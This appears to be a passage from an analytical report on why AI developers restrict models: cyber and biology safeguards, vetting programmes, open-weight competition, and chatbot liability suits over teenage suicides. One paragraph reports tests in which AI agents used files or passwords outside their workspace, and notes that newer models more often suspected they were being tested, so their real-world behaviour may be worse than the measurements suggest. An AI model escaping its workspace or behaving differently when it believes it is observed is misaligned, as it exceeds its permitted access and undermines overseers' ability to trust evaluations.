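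Fear of government action became a stronger motive in June. Anthropic disabled both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide after a US government order, as tbreak recounts. Fable had been on sale for at most three weeks. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that the models returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks, in over 99 percent of cases, the technique that had prompted the export controls. After the shutdown, AI developers knew that a failed safeguard could halt all sales of a model at once.

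The order also means that the later products did not develop under neutral regulation. Anthropic designed its access programme for biologists with the US government, and at first offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations while it coordinated wider access with officials. The clearest evidence of voluntary restraint comes from before the order, when Anthropic launched Mythos Preview in April and the first Fable safeguards in early June. Even then, the company may have acted partly to avoid such an order, much as the scanner makers may have cut radiation doses to avoid stricter rules.

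Reputation is the hardest motive to isolate, because a safeguard that prevents a scandal also prevents lawsuits and government orders. It motivates developers most when a failure could also hurt their customers, as when an AI agent breaks out of its workspace. Anthropic tested for this in more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. The share of scenarios in which the model used files or passwords outside its workspace fell from 39 percent for Mythos 5 to 21 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 3.1 percent for Mythos 5.2. But the newest models more often expressed suspicion that they were being tested than other recent Claude models did, so they may behave worse in real use than these figures suggest.

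Some restrictions protect the company as well as the public. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* criticises safeguards that limited Fable 5's usefulness for developing competing AI models. Customers could see when a cybersecurity classifier intervened, but not when these safeguards did. Anthropic also fights *distillation*, in which a rival trains a model on Claude's answers. Preventing this benefits the public because the copies may lack safeguards, but it also benefits Anthropic because they would take its customers. A developer would invest in these protections even if it didn't care about public safety.

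### Promises that depend on competitors

The companies' own safety policies also rule out some unrestricted sales, but each company can change its own policy. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its policy's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

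The race model of Han and colleagues suggests that a promise to pause regardless of what rivals do is the kind that competition is most likely to break. Yet Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public only two months after the change. The two decisions are consistent if the difference between them is financial. A company that withholds one model for a few months can still sell its other products, while a pause in development threatens all of its future ones.

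The company also judges for itself whether a model has crossed the thresholds in its policy. One threshold is AI that doubles the speed of Anthropic's research progress. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi objects that the company treated Mythos 5.2 as below that threshold although the estimated speed-up was 1.88, with an uncertainty range from 1.62 to 2.28. The day after the release, Anthropic stated in its filing for a stock market listing that it had met the threshold, because of the progress it expected from future models. thezvi finds the company's conclusions on cybersecurity and biology more reasonable, but complains that it does not say what results would have changed them.

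### Whether the hazard is replaced or only divided

Anthropic sells Fable alongside Mythos rather than as a replacement. Having Fable, the public version, makes it easier to keep Mythos on sale because the two share most of their development costs. Selling both also removes one incentive described earlier. If network testers could buy only Fable, Anthropic would have to find a safer way to serve them or lose their business. Because they can apply for Mythos, Anthropic keeps their business without having to find a safer way to serve them.

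Dividing the buyers can still prevent most of the harm, because nearly all of it comes from a few criminals. In the first cybersecurity example, the unrestricted model did $30 of damage to outsiders per customer and the restricted one $5. If a share *p* of the criminal use gets through the vetting, average damage is

*h* + *p*(*H* − *h*)

With perfect vetting, the damage stays at $5. If a tenth gets through, it rises to $7.50, still only a quarter of the original damage. But *p* could grow as the programme does. Glasswing began with about 50 organisations, and anyone on a paid plan can now apply for some form of verified access.

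The $30 figure is based on the assumption that the developer would otherwise have sold the unrestricted model to everyone. If it would otherwise have released nothing new, the public would have kept using the older Opus models. Fable sends flagged requests to those same models, so with perfect classifiers it would give criminals no new hacking ability. In practice, the added harm comes from requests the classifiers miss, and a general release gives far more people the chance to get past them than a vetted programme does. So although Fable is a safer substitute for an unrestricted release, it may be riskier than releasing nothing new.

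Criminals can also turn to open-weight models, as some people who had misused OxyContin turned to heroin. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best models overall, on an index that combines many benchmarks. The gap may be wider for long and complicated attacks, which such an index barely covers, and it changes with each release. Suppose criminals using an open-weight model do $20 of damage per customer of the leading model. If a tenth of the criminals pass the vetting and the rest use the open-weight model, the average damage per customer is $21 instead of $7.50, so the restriction prevents $9 of damage per customer instead of $22.50.

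When open-weight models are only a few months behind, the developer also has less reason to restrict its own. Honest customers who find the classifiers irritating can switch to one of those models, so the developer loses their fees while its restrictions prevent less and less harm. Loosening the restrictions would then be reasonable, at least for tasks that open-weight models already perform well.

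The delay can still be valuable in cybersecurity because defenders can use it to repair flaws before attackers have an equally good tool. OpenAI gives this reason for expanding Daybreak, and it is the best argument for giving vetted organisations the full model first. A flaw that a Glasswing partner repairs stays repaired when open-weight models become as capable. But finding a flaw takes less time than getting every hospital to install the repair, and some will still be running the old software three months later. A head start is less useful in biology because the human immune system can't be patched like software, and developing a vaccine usually takes much longer than three months.

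## Chatbots redesigned after lawsuits

Liability is only one of several possible reasons developers restrict cyber and biology models, so its effect is hard to isolate. The effect should be easier to see in consumer chatbots, because families have been suing their developers since October 2024. The two main defendants, Character Technologies and OpenAI, have both changed what they offer teenagers.

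### The lawsuits up to December 2026

Character Technologies runs Character.AI, an app where users talk to chatbots that play fictional or real people. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after becoming deeply attached to one of its chatbots. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October. She alleged that the company had done too little to prevent such a relationship or to respond when her son wrote about harming himself (Duffy, 2026, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). She also sued Google, which had rehired the company's founders as part of a $2.7 billion licensing deal.

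In May 2025 a federal judge let the case go ahead. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that she found the chatbot to be a product for Garcia's claims because they concerned specific design features. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes that question as still open. The two accounts are largely compatible, because the judge was deciding whether Garcia would have a valid claim if her allegations were true, not whether the app was defective. She also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's answers as constitutionally protected speech. K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026) notes that she also allowed claims against an upstream technology company.

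In August 2025, Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, alleging that ChatGPT had given him information about methods. OpenAI denied the allegations and argued that Adam's misuse of ChatGPT had contributed to any harm, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. OpenAI also calls ChatGPT a service. If a court agreed, the product liability claims would probably fail, though negligence claims could continue.

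More families sued, and in February 2026 a San Francisco court consolidated 12 suits against OpenAI. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) describes eight of them. Five of those eight concern the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48.

Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's case and four others. They did not disclose the terms, so other developers cannot tell how much a safer design would have saved the defendants. The suits against OpenAI have continued. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts on 14 October.

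No chatbot case appears to have reached a jury verdict by early December 2026. The closest verdict came in a California social media trial, where a jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a minor and awarded millions of dollars, according to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*. In June 2026 the judge refused to overturn the verdict, citing evidence that Instagram's design had hurt the plaintiff regardless of the content she saw. Meta expects to win on appeal.

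### What the companies changed for teenagers

Character.AI began with small additions. When Garcia sued, it announced pop-up messages directing users to a suicide helpline, and in December 2024 it introduced a separate, more cautious model for teenagers. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, recounts that Futurism journalists tested the app shortly after Garcia's suit and found many chatbots devoted to suicide, including one that discouraged a tester from calling a helpline.

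In October 2025 the company went much further and announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18. The ban took effect on 25 November. The company offered teenagers "Stories" instead, in which they pick characters and a genre and then steer the plot by choosing between options. This removes the long private conversation in which Garcia's son became dependent, along with what many teenagers came for. Stories is hardly a substitute for someone who wanted a companion, and the change is closer to withdrawing the product from one group of customers.

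OpenAI kept open-ended chat for teenagers but added controls. Since late September 2025, parents have been able to link their account to their child's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. In January 2026, OpenAI began estimating users' ages from how they use the service. Users it judges to be under 18 get stricter limits on subjects such as self-harm and sexual role play. An adult the system mistakes for a child can prove their age with a selfie or an identity document.

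There is little independent evidence that these changes made teenagers safer, and one later death raises doubts. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died in April 2026, about three months after OpenAI began predicting users' ages. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), his family alleges that he asked ChatGPT about ending his life 23 days before he died and that nobody alerted his parents. OpenAI has yet to answer the claims at trial, and one death cannot show whether the changes reduced harm overall. But the alerts reach only parents who have linked their accounts, and parents like the Habibs, who describe a happy boy with no history of mental illness, have little reason to set up the controls.

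Age restrictions also do nothing for adults, who account for three of the five deaths in those eight cases. OpenAI changed the model for all users too. In October 2025 it said an update had cut unsatisfactory answers in sensitive conversations by 65 to 80 percent, but OpenAI itself defined what counted as unsatisfactory and measured the change.

### What the ban cost Character.AI

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, and its court papers allow a rough estimate of what share of its users the ban affected. According to Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026), state officials citing court documents said the company had more than 21 million American accounts, of which more than 2.1 million, about a tenth, were registered to under-18s.

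The company's revenue peaked at $5.3 million a month, and it spent an average of $10 million a month on computing in 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which relays press reports of the chief executive's declaration. If teenagers brought in a tenth of the revenue and used a tenth of the computing, the ban cost the company at most about $530,000 a month and saved it about $1 million a month, so it may have saved money overall.

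This estimate is crude because many children lie about their age, teenagers may pay less or chat longer than adults, and some of the computing went into training models. A company that hopes to raise money also values users who lose it money today. Still, the calculation suggests that even modest liability could have been decisive. If each serious lawsuit costs $5 million in fees and settlement (an invented figure), avoiding two a year would more than cover the $6.4 million of lost revenue, even with no saving on computing.

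Character.AI had 20 million monthly users in October 2024, according to Kurir's *Od startapa vrednog milijardu dolara do stečaja*, and 12 million two years later, according to Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*. If a tenth of the original users were minors, the ban on minors explains at most a quarter of the fall. The app also introduced advertising and moved to cheaper models over the same period, and either change could have driven people away.

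The lawsuits did not ruin Character.ai by themselves. By August 2026, it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that the company partly blamed legal costs but described its business as unsustainable even without them. OpenAI has far more revenue to protect, and no comparable public figure exists for the cost of its changes.

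### Lawsuits, regulators and the press

Families were not the only people putting pressure on these companies. The main events came close together:

| Date | Lawsuits and official pressure | Product changes |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character.AI | Character.AI announces helpline messages |
| December 2024 | Families in Texas sue Character.AI | Character.AI introduces a model for teenagers |
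| May 2025 | Judge lets Garcia's case go ahead | None of note |
| August 2025 | The Raines sue OpenAI; 44 attorneys general write to chatbot companies | OpenAI promises parental controls |
| September 2025 | Federal Trade Commission questions seven companies | OpenAI launches parental controls |
| October 2025 | California enacts its companion-chatbot law | Character.AI announces the end of open-ended chat for under-18s |
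| November 2025 | More families sue OpenAI | The ban takes effect and Stories begins |
| January 2026 | California's law takes effect; Character.AI and Google agree to settle | OpenAI begins age prediction |

California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, cannot explain most of these changes. Governor Newsom signed it on 13 October 2025, two weeks after OpenAI launched its parental controls and a year after Character.AI's first safeguards. The law requires a company to tell users that a companion chatbot is artificial if they might think otherwise, and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If the company knows a user is a minor, it must also remind them every three hours to take a break, and must take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit images. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000.

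SB 243 does not require parental alerts, age prediction or an end to open-ended chat. Character.AI announced its ban on open-ended chat for minors 16 days after the signing, and the ban went well beyond what the law requires. The law may still have encouraged it, because a company that keeps minors out of its chats has less to comply with. The day before the announcement, senators had also introduced a federal bill to keep minors away from AI companions, so the company may have hoped to prevent a stricter rule.

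The company explained the ban by citing questions, including some from regulators, about how teenagers should use the technology. Gulf News' *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* links the decision to the uproar over Setzer's death. The company did not mention liability, but this means little, since no defendant wants to suggest that its old design was dangerous. The redesign itself carried less legal risk because of the evidence rule on later safety improvements.

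The order of events is evidence against the simplest version of the liability theory, that developers respond mainly to court rulings. Under that theory, the ruling of May 2025 should have prompted a large change, because it was the first sign that such claims could succeed. Character.AI instead acted as soon as Garcia sued, before any judge had ruled, and took its biggest step five months after the ruling. OpenAI released parental controls barely a month after the Raines sued. It had probably begun some of the work already, in which case the suit affected when the controls were released more than whether they were.

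Press coverage alone can have a similar effect. Meta restricted its chatbots' conversations with teenagers in August 2025 after Reuters published its internal rules. But the effects of lawsuits and publicity are hard to separate here, because reporters and officials got the chat logs that made the stories so damaging from the families' complaints. The threat of liability probably hastened changes that cost the companies little, and much of its effect probably came through the companies' concern for their reputations.

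Medical device makers tended to hold back new products during lawsuits, but these companies redesigned within weeks. One likely reason is that a company that hosts its chatbot can change it for every user at once, and each day it keeps the old version running adds possible claimants. Character.AI's ban may also help people suing its competitors. A family suing over harm to a 15-year-old can now point to a company that stopped offering open-ended chat to children and kept operating for almost a year before filing for bankruptcy.

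### Harm from cyber and biological misuse

In most of these cases the victim was the user. The family knew which chatbot he had used, and the conversations were often still on his phone or account, so the family could show a court what the chatbot had written and when. If an attacker uses a chatbot to help disable a hospital's computers, the hospital has no such record, because the attacker has the conversation.

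A few suits against OpenAI concern harm to people other than the user. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025, and both estates have sued. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that a federal judge let the suit over Soelberg's death continue alongside the state case over his mother's. The judge observed that encouraging self-harm and encouraging harm to others raise different questions. The widow of a man killed in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University and a man who alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him have also sued.

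If plaintiffs win such cases, developers will have more reason to prevent external harm. But these cases involve crimes with a known suspect whose conversations investigators can obtain. When someone breaks into computers from another country, investigators may never identify them.

The safeguards also cost the seller different amounts. Excluding teenagers cost Character.AI little, whereas limits on a cybersecurity model put off its best-paying customers, the network testers. Liability high enough to end teenage companion chat might therefore not lead a developer to restrict a model's ability to write attacks.

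Even for chatbots, the defendant's ability to pay has been a problem. The company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) reports bids of about $52 million for Character.AI's assets, including more than $32 million for the platform. A court in Delaware scheduled a hearing on the sales for 7 and 8 December. Buyers in such sales can usually leave most of the old company's debts behind, so claims over past deaths would put little pressure on the new owner. The company promises that no accounts of under-18s will transfer and that the buyer will maintain its safety standards.

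A group of states wants firmer protection and has asked that any sale include safeguards for children, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Attorney General Rayfield Takes Action to Protect Kids and Consumers* (2026). Google could afford to settle with the families whatever happened to Character.AI, but the developer of a biological design tool might be a university laboratory with no wealthy partner.
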